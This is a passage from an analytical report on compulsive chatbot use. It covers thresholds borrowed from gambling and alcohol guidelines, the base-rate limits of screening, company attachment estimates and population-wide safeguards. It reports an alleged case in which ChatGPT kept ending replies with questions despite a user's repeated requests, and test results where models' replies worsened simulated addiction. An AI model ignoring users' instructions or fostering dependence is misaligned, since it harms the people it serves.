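|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1.81 | 2.72 | 3.02 | 3.76 |
| Compulsive use | 2.03 | 2.80 | 3.20 | 3.69 |
| Academic avoidance | 1.78 | 3.05 | 2.84 | 3.55 |
| Academic anxiety | 2.25 | 3.72 | 2.94 | 4.01 |
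| Sleep problems | 4.11 | 5.72 | 8.56 | 9.34 |
| Psychological distress | 1.96 | 2.76 | 2.81 | 3.52 |

The high-risk students score worse than the low-risk students on everything, so those two groups differ in degree. The two middle groups also differ in the kind of problem they have. The anxiety-prone students are about 0.9 standard deviations more anxious than the sleep-disrupted students, whose sleep problems are about one standard deviation worse. A university might reasonably offer these two groups different help. On loss of control and compulsive use, however, scores rise across the four groups with no large gap between one group and the next.

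The method can produce groups even where none exist naturally, just as a tailor can divide a continuous range of heights into small, medium and large. The program assigned most students to a group with high probability (at least 0.90 on average), but it would also do that with arbitrary groups like clothing sizes. One common measure of fit, for which lower is better, was still improving when the researchers went from four groups (23,750) to five (23,645). They made a sensible judgment to stop at four, because the fifth group would have contained only 4.2% of the students and another test did not support it.

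Half of the measures aren't specific to AI, so a student could move towards the high-risk group because of exam nerves or noisy neighbours. The study helps show which problems occur together, but it doesn't identify a point at which AI use becomes harmful.

### How Canada set limits for gambling and drinking

Public health bodies have set limits for other habits without finding such a point. Canada's guidelines for lower-risk gambling advise people to spend no more than 1% of their pre-tax household income, gamble on no more than four days a month, and regularly play no more than two types of game.

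The limits came from 11 surveys in eight countries, with around 60,000 gamblers in all. According to Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines' *The Science Behind the Guidelines*, the researchers compared how much people gambled with the harm they reported. For any possible limit, they could work out its sensitivity, here the share of harmed gamblers who exceed it, and its specificity, the share of unharmed gamblers who stay within it. They set a lower limit where the Youden index was highest:

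Youden index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For example, if 70% of harmed gamblers and 30% of unharmed ones gamble on more than four days a month, the index for a four-day limit is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, on a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The researchers also set a higher limit, chosen to keep as many unharmed gamblers as possible within it while at least half of the harmed ones still exceeded it.

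This gave them a range for each habit, with risk likely to increase somewhere between five and eight days of gambling a month. They chose the cautious end, partly because gamblers in a survey found four days more appropriate than six and because "about once a week" is easy to remember. Risk does not jump at five days. Compared with people who gambled at most once a month, those who gambled on three or four days had 2.0 to 2.8 times the risk of harm, depending on the type of harm, and those who gambled on five or six days had 2.1 to 2.5 times the risk. The researchers found no reliable limit for the length of a gambling session, so a limit for chatbot sessions may also be hard to set.

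A later test shows that such a limit can be far off. The original surveys had measured spending and harm at the same time, whereas *A Longitudinal Investigation of Lower-Risk Gambling Limits in the Canadian National Study* (2024) used gambling at one time to predict later harm. The limits on days and types of game held up well, but the spending limit came out at 3.4–6.4% of income instead of 1%.

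Canada bases its alcohol guidance on the lifetime risk of dying from drinking. It classes up to two drinks a week as low risk, about 1 in 1,000, and three to six as moderate risk, up to about 1 in 100. The previous guidance, from 2011, allowed ten drinks a week for women and 15 for men. New evidence contributed to the change, but someone also had to decide that a risk of 1 in 1,000 counts as low. By contrast, new US dietary guidelines dropped the limits of two drinks a day for men and one for women and simply advise people to drink less, DiNapoli and Rumney reported for Reuters in January 2026.

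### What a limit for chatbots would need

Researchers would first need a unit for measuring chatbot use. A standard drink in Canada contains 13.45 grams of alcohol whether it is beer or whisky, but an hour of debugging and an hour of talking about a dead wife are not equal doses. Gambling has no standard unit either, since ten minutes on a slot machine may do more damage than an hour of bingo, but gambling researchers could at least measure the money spent. For chatbots, the number of nights someone stayed up chatting later than they meant to might predict harm better than total hours do.

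Researchers would also need a measure of harm that doesn't just measure heavy use. The gambling surveys covered money, health, feelings and relationships. A chatbot survey could cover sleep, grades, work and friends, and researchers could check some of the answers against records. Companies have exact logs of use, so if users agreed to share these, researchers wouldn't have to rely on users' memories. They would need to follow large samples, including people other than students, for a year or more, or they could repeat the mistake over gambling expenditure.

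Even with all this, a single limit might not work. Drinking more alcohol raises the risk for nearly everyone, although more steeply for some people than for others. With chatbots, an extra hour might make the widower less lonely and the undergraduate more so. If researchers averaged the two, the effects would cancel out, and they might conclude that time does not matter. This could explain why session length did not significantly predict loneliness in the survey by Liu and colleagues after they adjusted for personality, social networks and other factors. But the result would look the same if session length had no effect on anyone.

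### Drawing a line on a continuum

Vasiliu places chatbot use on a continuum from adaptive engagement to problematic use. On this view, no natural threshold separates moderate use from harmful use. The evidence mostly supports this, since harm in gamblers rises without an obvious break and the Chinese students' loss of control rises in steps from one group to the next.

The 2010 gaming study used continuous scores for similar reasons. Charlton and Danforth admit that clinicians are less used to them, but argue that where a boundary is indistinct, a vague answer is at least not misleading. They suggest comparing a patient's addiction score with the normal range for the activity. That would help a clinician notice an unusual patient, but an unusual score doesn't mean the patient is unwell. And if a new product made everyone's use more compulsive, the normal range would shift too.

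The usual reply is that medicine often draws lines on continua. The risk of a stroke rises steadily with blood pressure, with no jump at any particular reading, but doctors still need to decide whom to treat. For a long time most of them used a cutoff of 140/90. American cardiologists lowered theirs to 130/80 in 2017. Millions more people were then classified as having high blood pressure, though their arteries hadn't changed, and few people concluded from this that high blood pressure isn't a real condition.

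This reply is right that the lack of a natural threshold is no reason to refuse to draw a line, and anyone who thinks the undergraduate needs help has already drawn one. But doctors can defend their line for high blood pressure because a reading means much the same in everyone, studies have followed patients for decades, and trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Compulsive chatbot use has no comparable evidence. The lack of treatment trials is the most serious gap, because without them nobody knows at what point intervening does more good than harm.

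The right threshold also depends on what happens to people who cross it. A reminder at two in the morning that it is late does the programmer almost no harm if she is working to a deadline, so a low threshold is reasonable for reminders. Locking her account or diagnosing her could make her lose a job, so either would need clear evidence that she has lost control of her use and that it is harming her. For the widower, a single assessment is not enough at any threshold. His doctor could ask him again in six months whether he still feels better and whom he has seen that week.

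## Can screening find the people at risk?

There are three main ways to decide whose chatbot use has crossed a threshold. A clinician can ask a patient about chatbot use during an appointment. A university, health service or company can give users a questionnaire. A company can run a classifier, a program that sorts people or conversations into categories, on what users type and when they type it.

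A doctor, a questionnaire and the chatbot company's records would each pick up different facts about an undergraduate who is still messaging a chatbot at five in the morning. Her doctor could learn that she misses lectures and has deleted the app three times, but only if she makes an appointment and admits it. A questionnaire could cover both, though researchers have not agreed on a score that marks compulsive use. The company has the exact time of every message and doesn't need her cooperation, but it can't tell from her questions about coursework that she is missing lectures.

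### Why a good test can be wrong most of the time

Whoever does the screening needs to know how many of the people they flag really have the problem. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the problem is (the base rate) as well as on the test:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of people the test flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags in total.

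Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which would be excellent for a psychological problem. A company runs it on 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 1.2 million, are affected. The test flags 90% of them, or 1.08 million. It also flags 1% of the other 798.8 million, or 7.99 million, so only 12% of the people it flags are affected.

Suppose a clinic uses the same test on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are affected. The test flags 180 of the 200 and eight of the other 800, so 96% of the people it flags are affected. The test is no better than before, but the clinic has far fewer unaffected people to flag by mistake.

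| Share of people affected | Flags that are right, at 99% specificity | Flags that are right, at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 12% | 1% |
| 1% | 48% | 8% |
| 5% | 83% | 32% |
| 20% | 96% | 69% |

The 20% figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how many clinic patients use chatbots compulsively. But even at 5%, a much larger share of the clinic's flags would be right than of the company's. For half of the company's flags to be right, its test could wrongly flag no more than about one unaffected user in 740.

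Repeating the test would give the company more false flags. If it ran the test every week and the errors were random, about 41% of unaffected users would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. In practice the errors would fall on fewer people, but some of them, such as a novelist who drafts love letters with ChatGPT, would be flagged repeatedly.

Testing everyone flagged a second time could help a great deal. If the second test were as good as the first and its errors were unrelated, 92% of the remaining flags would be correct. But a second classifier would probably make many of the same mistakes about the novelist, so the company would do better to have a person ask. Ten-minute conversations with nine million people would take 1.5 million hours, or a week's full-time work for about 38,000 staff.

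### What OpenAI's 0.15% counts

The base rate in this example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. One sign it looks for is exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

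The figure measures attachment rather than compulsive use, so it could include the widower and leave out a programmer who can't stop asking for new versions of an app. OpenAI's definition of concerning attachment includes harm to the rest of a person's life, but a company can usually learn of such harm only if the user mentions it.

The rate also comes from a detector that makes mistakes. OpenAI says in a footnote that useful recall (sensitivity) means tolerating some false positives, and that even a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It gives no figure for recall or precision (positive predictive value), so outsiders can't work out how many of the 1.2 million were really attached.

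At rates this low, small errors can greatly change the estimate. If 0.15% is the uncorrected share of users the system flagged, its specificity must be at least 99.85%, because a worse system would flag more people than that by mistake alone. If its sensitivity is 90%, then with a specificity of 99.9%, two thirds of the flags would be wrong and the true rate would be about 0.06%. With a specificity of 99.99%, most flags would be right and the true rate would be about 0.16%. OpenAI may have corrected its estimate for such errors, but it doesn't say so, though it does warn that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

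In the same report, clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time when judging whether the model's replies were desirable. They were not judging whether users were attached, so this figure does not measure the detector's accuracy. The agreement is moderate at best, since two people who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

OpenAI also reported that, after an update to GPT-5, replies that fell short of its rules on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in ordinary use. Across all the mental health topics it studied, the reduction was 65% to 80%. In 507 difficult conversations about reliance, clinicians found that the updated model gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The updated model scored 97% for compliance on an automated test, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5.

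These results describe what the model writes, and OpenAI did not report whether any users became less reliant on the model. In one of OpenAI's examples of a better reply, ChatGPT encourages a user who prefers AI to real people to keep up human contact. It then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier, which gives the user a reason to continue the conversation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's 0.15% figure as evidence that some users have developed, or are at risk of, "pathological emotional dependence", which it defines by features such as craving and self-deception. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI made, because the figure counts possible attachment and can't show that any user has these features.

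### Newer figures

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It also rated them for conditions that could make this more likely. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which Anthropic says includes acute crises. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports rates of one in 1,200 for emotional attachment and one in 2,500 for reliance and dependency.

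Anthropic's attachment rate of one in 1,200 (0.08%) is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users, so the lower figure does not show that Claude users are less attached than ChatGPT users. OpenAI's own rate is five times higher for users than for messages. The companies also defined attachment differently. Sharma and colleagues analysed each transcript separately to protect privacy, so they could not have detected someone who came back night after night.

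They also found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company therefore can't rely on user complaints to find conversations that may be harming users.

OpenAI's next update, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), gave no new rate for attachment. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that users ask for life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of which are about relationships and other interpersonal problems. The figure counts topics, and most of these users presumably just want advice. But a crude classifier that treated talk about personal problems as a warning sign could flag many of their conversations.

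### Gambling companies have tried this already

Online gambling is the nearest tested precedent. At least 11 European countries have laws or principles that make gambling companies responsible for spotting customers in trouble, and many companies do it by tracking how people bet. They have a big advantage over a chatbot company because the problem they are looking for is much more common. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 16% of people who play online casino games or slots are problem gamblers, roughly 100 times OpenAI's rate for attachment.

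An early study for the charity GambleAware (2017) concluded that gambling companies could accurately detect problem gamblers with 22 markers, such as the size of their bets, and could calculate a first risk score from a week of data. Companies now advertise accuracies of over 80%, 87% and over 90%. Ghaharian and colleagues point out that nobody has independently reviewed these claims, and that accuracy is a misleading measure for rare problems. If 10% of customers have a problem, a program that flags nobody is 90% accurate. A chatbot company that flagged nobody as attached would likewise classify 99.85% of its users correctly.

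Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, summarise several studies that compared players' betting records with their answers to a standard questionnaire. In one, Murch and colleagues studied 9,145 customers of a gambling site in Quebec. Their model had an area under the curve of 84%, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen at-risk gambler higher than a randomly chosen other customer 84% of the time. Auer and Griffiths suspect that this figure overstates how well the model works, because many of the customers hardly gambled and were easy to rule out.

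Perrot and colleagues sorted French gamblers into four levels of risk. These are the shares that their models classified correctly:

| Gambler's level of risk on the questionnaire | Games of skill, such as poker and sports betting | Games of chance, such as lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 73% |
| Low | 24% | 27% |
| Moderate | 12% | 0% |
| High | 85% | 67% |

The models were fairly good at recognising people with no problem or a serious one, but poor at recognising those in between, whom an early-warning system would most need to find. Even the better figures would not be good enough for a chatbot company to rely on, because at a base rate of 0.15%, a test with 85% sensitivity and 84% specificity would flag so many people wrongly that fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be correct.

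A chatbot company would also lack the best clues. In Auer and Griffiths' own sample of 1,611 gamblers, the most useful signs included deposits per session, the amount bet per day and session length. Only session length has an obvious equivalent in chatbot use, and there it is weak evidence of harm. Gambling researchers could train their models on answers to an established questionnaire. Without one, a chatbot company might treat account deletion as a sign that someone had lost control. That could mislead, as self-exclusion can in gambling. Nearly a fifth of people who had barred themselves from a gambling site for six months had gambled there for less than a day.

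Delfabbro, Parke and Catania (2024) are less doubtful about tracking. In *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, they conclude that researchers have found markers that reliably distinguish levels of risk. Catania worked for the gambling company Kindred. The two reviews are compatible because markers can reliably separate groups of gamblers and still misclassify many individuals.

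### What happened to the gamblers who were flagged

Some interventions based on tracking have worked, at least for a while. Auer and Griffiths cite studies in which players spent less time and money after personalised messages about rising spending, heavy losses or gambling at night. In many places, companies also stop sending advertisements and bonuses to people rated high-risk, or bar them from certain games, sometimes because they are required to.

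But gambling companies often fail to flag problem gamblers. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, 2025) cites an evaluation of two groups of sports bettors in which under 1% ever crossed a risk threshold. Worldwide, more than 8% of sports bettors are problem gamblers. If these groups were typical, the thresholds missed nearly nine in ten problem gamblers, even if every flag was correct. In interviews, people with gambling problems have said that companies let them keep betting when their gambling was plainly excessive. In March 2025, the British regulator fined Corbett Bookmakers about £700,000, partly for failing to identify that a customer who had staked £23,674 in 13 days might be at risk.

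Companies may set high thresholds because they lose money by flagging good customers, or because a lower threshold would bother many people who are fine. Ghaharian and colleagues warn that those people may move to a competitor. The British Gambling Commission wants companies to keep thresholds low enough to catch people early, and to treat a flag only as a reason to talk to the customer. This advice is sensible, but it is easier to follow with a bookmaker's customers than with 800 million chatbot users.

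### Present harm and future harm

Detecting that someone is in trouble is easier than predicting it. Marionneau and colleagues reviewed 31 academic studies and 11 commercial systems for detecting gambling harm, and found that most of the models identify harm that has already happened. Thirteen of the studies made forecasts, but usually only for the following day. Some of these forecasts were really tests of whether betting records matched what people said about their own recent past.

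A chatbot company might detect present harm when the undergraduate types that she has missed another week of lectures. To predict harm, it would have to distinguish the doctoral student, whose thesis is on schedule, from the many people who work late and will never have a problem. The known risk markers are too weak for this. Among Chinese school pupils, the association between depression and later dependence on AI was about 0.10. If a marker correlates at 0.10 with later dependence, about 13% of the people in its top tenth will end up in the top tenth for dependence, compared with 10% by chance.

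Researchers are looking for better markers. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) examines how people's motives for social and emotional use relate to problematic use. Even a good marker would be hard to check once anyone acted on it, because a flagged user who gets help and stays well looks like a false alarm. A company could tell whether the marker worked only by leaving some flagged users without the extra help and comparing the two groups.

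### Asking patients

Screening is easier for clinicians, because people who seek mental health care are more likely to be in difficulty, and they often use chatbots. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which almost half of the severely distressed adults who used generative AI turned to it for help. This doesn't give a base rate for compulsive use, because seeking help from a chatbot isn't a problem in itself, but it does mean clinicians who ask about chatbot use will often have something to discuss.

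Saba and Weeks (2026), in *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, a short article in JAMA Psychiatry, recommend that clinicians ask patients about their AI use. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) cites the article as reporting that 13.1% of young Americans, and 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21, have sought mental health advice from AI. In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026), an NPR story, Saba suggests that a therapist might mention hearing from many people who use ChatGPT for emotional support, then ask whether the patient has tried it. The therapist would then ask what helped and what didn't, and offer to explain the risks. Saba compares this to asking about sleep, diet or alcohol, and wants therapists to be curious about the answer without judging it.

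The suggested opening helps put people at ease, but it would miss some of those with the worst habits. Ashton, the teenager with OCD who secretly uploaded photographs of his skin for two months, thought of the AI as a kind of Google search. He and the programmer could both truthfully have said that they didn't use AI for emotional support.

A proposal in The BMJ comes closer to screening for compulsive use. Shelmerdine and Nour suggest that clinicians first ask a gentle question about problematic chatbot use, especially around holidays, and then, if necessary, ask directly about compulsive use, dependency and emotional attachment. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* labels the article as opinion without external peer review.

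The most detailed guide is *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026). It covers what people use AI for and why, how attached they are to it, whether it has affected their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their daily life. A clinician might ask what it is like when the patient can't use AI, or how AI has changed their sleep. The guide has no question about failed attempts to cut down, so a clinician assessing compulsive use would need to add one. Hudon and colleagues developed the guide from published research and their own judgement. They stress that nobody has validated it and that it is not meant for screening or predicting risk.

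A clinical conversation has no known sensitivity or specificity, and the 96% in the worked example doesn't apply to it. This matters less than it would for a classifier, because a clinician who suspects a problem can ask another question, ask for an example, check whether depression explains it better, and change their mind later.

### Concealment, stigma and privacy

Patients often don't mention their chatbot use, perhaps because nobody asks them. In a Belgian survey, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 42 of the students who had used chatbots for their mental health were or had been in treatment, and 35 of them had not told their therapist about it. Some may have finished treatment before they ever used a chatbot, so this figure may overstate concealment. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, also finds that many patients use AI and few tell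 their clinicians, although it is unproven that this makes their treatment worse.

Shame is another likely reason. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told NPR that people often tell chatbots things they can't tell others for fear of being judged. If they learned that the company was checking their messages for signs of dependence, they might stop confiding in the chatbot or choose their words more carefully. The classifier would then miss some of the people it was meant to find, and those people would lose a place to talk.

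Screening by a company also intrudes on far more people than it could help. To detect compulsive use, the company would need to link each person's conversations over weeks, because a single transcript can't show a pattern such as ten late nights. Sharma and colleagues avoided this linking to protect privacy. The conversations may include medical records and details about relatives who never gave consent. A classifier that used only the times of messages would be less intrusive, but it would often fail to distinguish a programmer on a deadline from someone who can't stop.

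Some of the intrusion is avoidable. Dutch gambling companies must store playing data under pseudonyms in a digital vault. The Netherlands Gambling Authority's *Markers of Risk* explains that in principle only the regulator may look at this data, for supervision. A similar vault for chatbots would let a regulator study patterns of use without knowing who the users were, but it would not help anyone contact a particular user.

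Wrongly flagging someone does more harm if other people hear about it. Parents can already receive safety alerts about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a contact for it to notify when they might need support. Such alerts could be valuable in a suicidal crisis, when the chance to save someone outweighs the harm of a false alarm. If a company used them for compulsive use, with the test in the worked example, about seven in eight would go to a parent or spouse of someone who didn't have the problem.

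A company also sees only what people do on its own product, whereas a doctor can ask about every chatbot a patient uses. Hale (2026) reports in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that consumers are increasingly choosing Gemini, although ChatGPT still has over a billion monthly users. The man whose dating life The New York Times described used both ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who spends three hours a night on each of two chatbots would look like a moderate user to both companies, and anyone who resented a warning from one could switch to the other.

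### What is workable now

Of the screening methods, only a clinician's conversation with a patient is ready for use with individuals. It needs no new technology, it reaches people who are more likely to be affected, and clinicians can correct a mistake at the next appointment. They should treat it as ordinary history-taking and ask about using chatbots for work and reassurance as well as for company.

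Questionnaires are useful in research and could give a clinician a starting point with a patient, but they are not good enough to sort users into safe and at-risk groups. Company classifiers can show whether a new model replies better than the last one and, if the method stays the same, whether signs of attachment are becoming more common. They could also trigger a mild response, such as a reminder of the time. No company has published evidence that its classifier identifies compulsive users reliably enough to justify restricting an account or telling a relative.

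The clinical conversation leaves a large gap because it reaches only people who see a clinician. A doctor could learn most of what matters in a few minutes by asking the undergraduate how she is sleeping, what keeps her up and whether she has tried to stop. But she may never make an appointment, and only the company that runs the chatbot is in a position to notice that she is using it at five in the morning.

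## Should safeguards be aimed at risk groups or at all users?

If a company notices that an undergraduate is using its chatbot at five in the morning, it can help her individually or change the product for everyone. Doctors face the same choice in preventing disease. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose contrasted the high-risk strategy of finding and treating the people most likely to fall ill with the population strategy of lowering everyone's risk a little, for instance by putting less salt in bread.

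Rose observed that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Women over 40 are far more likely than younger women to have a child with Down's syndrome, but in the figures Rose used they had only 13% of the affected children. Women under 30 had half of them, because they had many more babies.

### How much harm falls outside the risk group

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 5% of them belong to a group at high risk of compulsive use.

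| | Users | Share who come to harm | People who come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk group | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 1% | 9,500 |

Members of the risk group are ten times as likely to come to harm as other users, but about two thirds of cases occur among other users. A programme that found every member of the risk group and eliminated their risk would prevent only 5,000 of the 14,500 cases. A product change that cut every user's risk by 35% would prevent slightly more. A more realistic programme might reach half of the risk group and halve their risk, which would prevent 1,250 cases. Cutting every user's risk by 9% would prevent slightly more than that.

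The conclusion reverses if harm is concentrated enough. A risk group that makes up 5% of users has most of the cases only if its members' risk is more than 19 times everyone else's. If the risk outside the group were 0.1% instead of 1%, only 950 people there would come to harm, and the group would have 84% of the cases. Even with the outside risk at 1%, the group would suffer slightly more than half of the total damage if its cases were twice as damaging on average. Targeting is also better if a treatment works well for the risk group while the general measure barely works, or makes the product worse for people who were fine.

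The known risk markers for chatbot users seem to raise risk by much less than tenfold. If belonging to the group only doubled a person's risk, from 1% to 2%, more than 90% of the harm would fall outside it. That favours safeguards for all users. But a few very susceptible people may suffer nearly all the harm without sharing any marker that a doctor or company could recognise. Targeting them would then be the right strategy, but nobody could carry it out. A safeguard for all users could still help them if it mainly affected people in trouble, as a reminder at three in the morning would.

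Rose also observed that a measure can do a lot for a population while offering little to each person in it, which he called the prevention paradox. In the example, 985,500 of the million users would never have come to harm. They have little reason to put up with much inconvenience, so a measure applied to all users has to be light.

### Changing what the chatbot says

A less relationship-seeking default has the best evidence of any measure studied in chatbots. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer models made people more attached without measurably improving their emotional health, and people found colder models about as helpful. A company could therefore make its default model less warm without making it much less useful, although nobody has shown that this would reduce compulsive use.

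A sudden change to a chatbot can hurt people who are already attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. If a safeguard is only a default, users can still choose a warmer setting, and those most prone to emotional reliance may be the first to do so.

Companies can also train a model to point users towards other people. Under OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, ChatGPT should support and respect users' real-world relationships. OpenAI has not reported whether such replies lead users to see more of their friends, although some of the Reddit users who did see more of their friends said that it had helped. The advice may be useless to someone who has nobody to call. A widower whose friends have died might benefit more from the name of a local gardening club.

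### Reminders and limits

ChatGPT already suggests a break during long sessions. No one seems to have published a trial of whether such reminders reduce compulsive chatbot use, so the best evidence comes from other products, and it is discouraging. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. A plain message led 0.67% of players to stop, and one with more personal feedback led 1.39% to stop. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could override. According to internal documents revealed in a lawsuit by Kentucky, the limit reduced use by about a minute and a half, from 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

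People respond better to limits they set themselves. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave a randomly chosen group an app for setting daily limits. Over 12 weeks, this group spent 16% less time on the social media and other apps in the study, or about 22 minutes less a day. The researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. The study was about phones, and its participants were ordinary users, many of whom would not have met the clinical definition of any disorder. But it suggests that a company could reduce unwanted use without first identifying who is at risk, because people who want a limit can set one themselves.

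For a general-purpose chatbot, the limit would need to apply to an activity rather than the whole account. The doctoral student might want to stop personal conversations at ten but keep getting help with her code. The company would have to sort her messages by subject and would sometimes make mistakes, but she would probably forgive them in a limit she had asked for.

Limits are less reliable when they depend on the model following an instruction. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes a lawsuit on behalf of Rita Chesterton, who allegedly talked to ChatGPT day and night while trying to work out whether she was autistic. According to the complaint, she repeatedly asked it to stop ending its replies with questions and suggestions, but it kept starting again. If that is true, she had identified one of the features that kept her talking and could not turn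 it off. A setting in the product would serve such users better than a request in the chat.

Self-exclusion is the strongest form of limit. In Britain, gamblers who register with the GAMSTOP scheme lose access to every licensed gambling site. Chatbots have no shared scheme, and giving up all of them could leave people without a tool they need for work. People would lose much less by excluding themselves only from role-play or companionship, though no trial has tested this.

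### Versions for teenagers

Teenagers are the one risk group that companies already treat separately. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their accounts and behaviour, and it restricts what the model will do for anyone it judges to be under 18. In August it added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger guardrails and parental controls (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

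Age is easier to screen for than compulsive use because minors are common. Suppose 10% of users are under 18, and a system correctly classifies 90% of them and 95% of adults. Two thirds of the users it restricts as minors would then be under 18. An adult who is wrongly restricted can also prove their age with an identity document, but no document can prove that someone is able to stop using a chatbot when they want to.

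It is unknown whether a teen version of a chatbot prevents compulsive use. In a lawsuit, Oregon's lawyers allege that users could easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens and that it failed to alert parents when a child asked about subjects such as suicide, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The allegations concern crises more than compulsive use. Experience with games is not encouraging either. From 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and six in the morning. Choi and colleagues (2018) found that the law had little practical effect on how long teenagers slept or used the internet, and the government later abolished it.

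The evidence that teenagers are more susceptible than adults is also inconsistent. A better reason for treating them differently is that adults routinely decide which risks children may take, for example by setting a bedtime, without having to show that the child is unusually susceptible.

### Testing models on simulated vulnerable users

Developers can also look for problems before releasing a model. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 18 reported cases of harm, three of which they classed as addiction. They had GPT-5 turn these cases into 2,160 scenarios involving people of different ages, sexes and incomes, and write the messages each person would send as their problem got worse.

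In one scenario, a young girl called Mia first chats with a chatbot about her puppy. She then calls it her secret best friend, is late for ballet because she would rather practise with it, and finally panics when it is unavailable. Four models replied to these messages, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely.

The models handled addiction and homicide worst. Excluding neutral replies, 54.7% of their replies on each subject made matters worse. GPT-5 did best, but addiction was its weakest subject, with 71.6% of its replies judged helpful. Sao10K Euryale, which people often use for role-play, made matters worse 74.2% of the time. The models also responded less well to early signs than to obvious trouble. Across all subjects, GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76.4% in the first stage to 93.0% in the fourth, so a model may miss a habit while it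 is still easy to break.

Age, sex and income explained 3.1% of the differences in outcome, while the model, the type of harm and its stage explained 96.1%. These figures are not enough to show that fixing models for everyone is the better approach, because age, sex and income are not the same as loneliness or OCD, and the larger figure combines the choice of model with how far the problem had gone.

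The test also can't show whether a good reply would have stopped Mia from getting worse, because GPT-5 wrote all her messages beforehand. One of the addiction cases was a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment who set out to meet a Meta chatbot that he believed was a real woman, and died after a fall. He seems to have been deceived, which is different from being unable to stop using a chatbot. The same company also made both the grading model and the best-scoring model.

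Even so, tests like this are a promising way to combine Rose's two strategies. Developers can imagine members of a risk group, find where the model fails them, and correct it for everyone, without any real user having to reveal a diagnosis.

### Whom European law protects

The European Union's AI Act defines a risk group in Article 5(1)(b), which bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the rule without meaning to, because it covers a system's effect as well as its objective.

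Being prone to compulsive use is not on the list, but some people who are prone to it would qualify as having a disability. The Act takes its definition of disability from another EU law, which covers long-term mental impairments that may hinder someone from taking a full part in society. Ashton, who was spending three hours a day checking his skin when he started treatment for OCD, would probably meet that definition, and he was also a minor. The programmer who can't stop asking for new versions of an app would not meet it unless the behavior stemmed from a disorder.

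The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also exclude loneliness from the category of "specific social or economic situation" because anyone can experience it. But they treat compulsive use as a possible harm to children, and give the example of a game that uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to keep them playing.

In 2023, the European Parliament proposed widening the list to include a person's "known or predicted personality traits". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes this proposal and criticises it for leaving the term undefined. Impulsivity might well have counted as such a trait. The final law omits personality traits, which makes it harder to argue that the law covers proneness to compulsion. Holla's *The AI Act explained*, a law firm's guide, does say that courts should read "vulnerabilities" broadly, to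 include emotional susceptibility. But the vulnerability must still come from age, disability or a social or economic situation.

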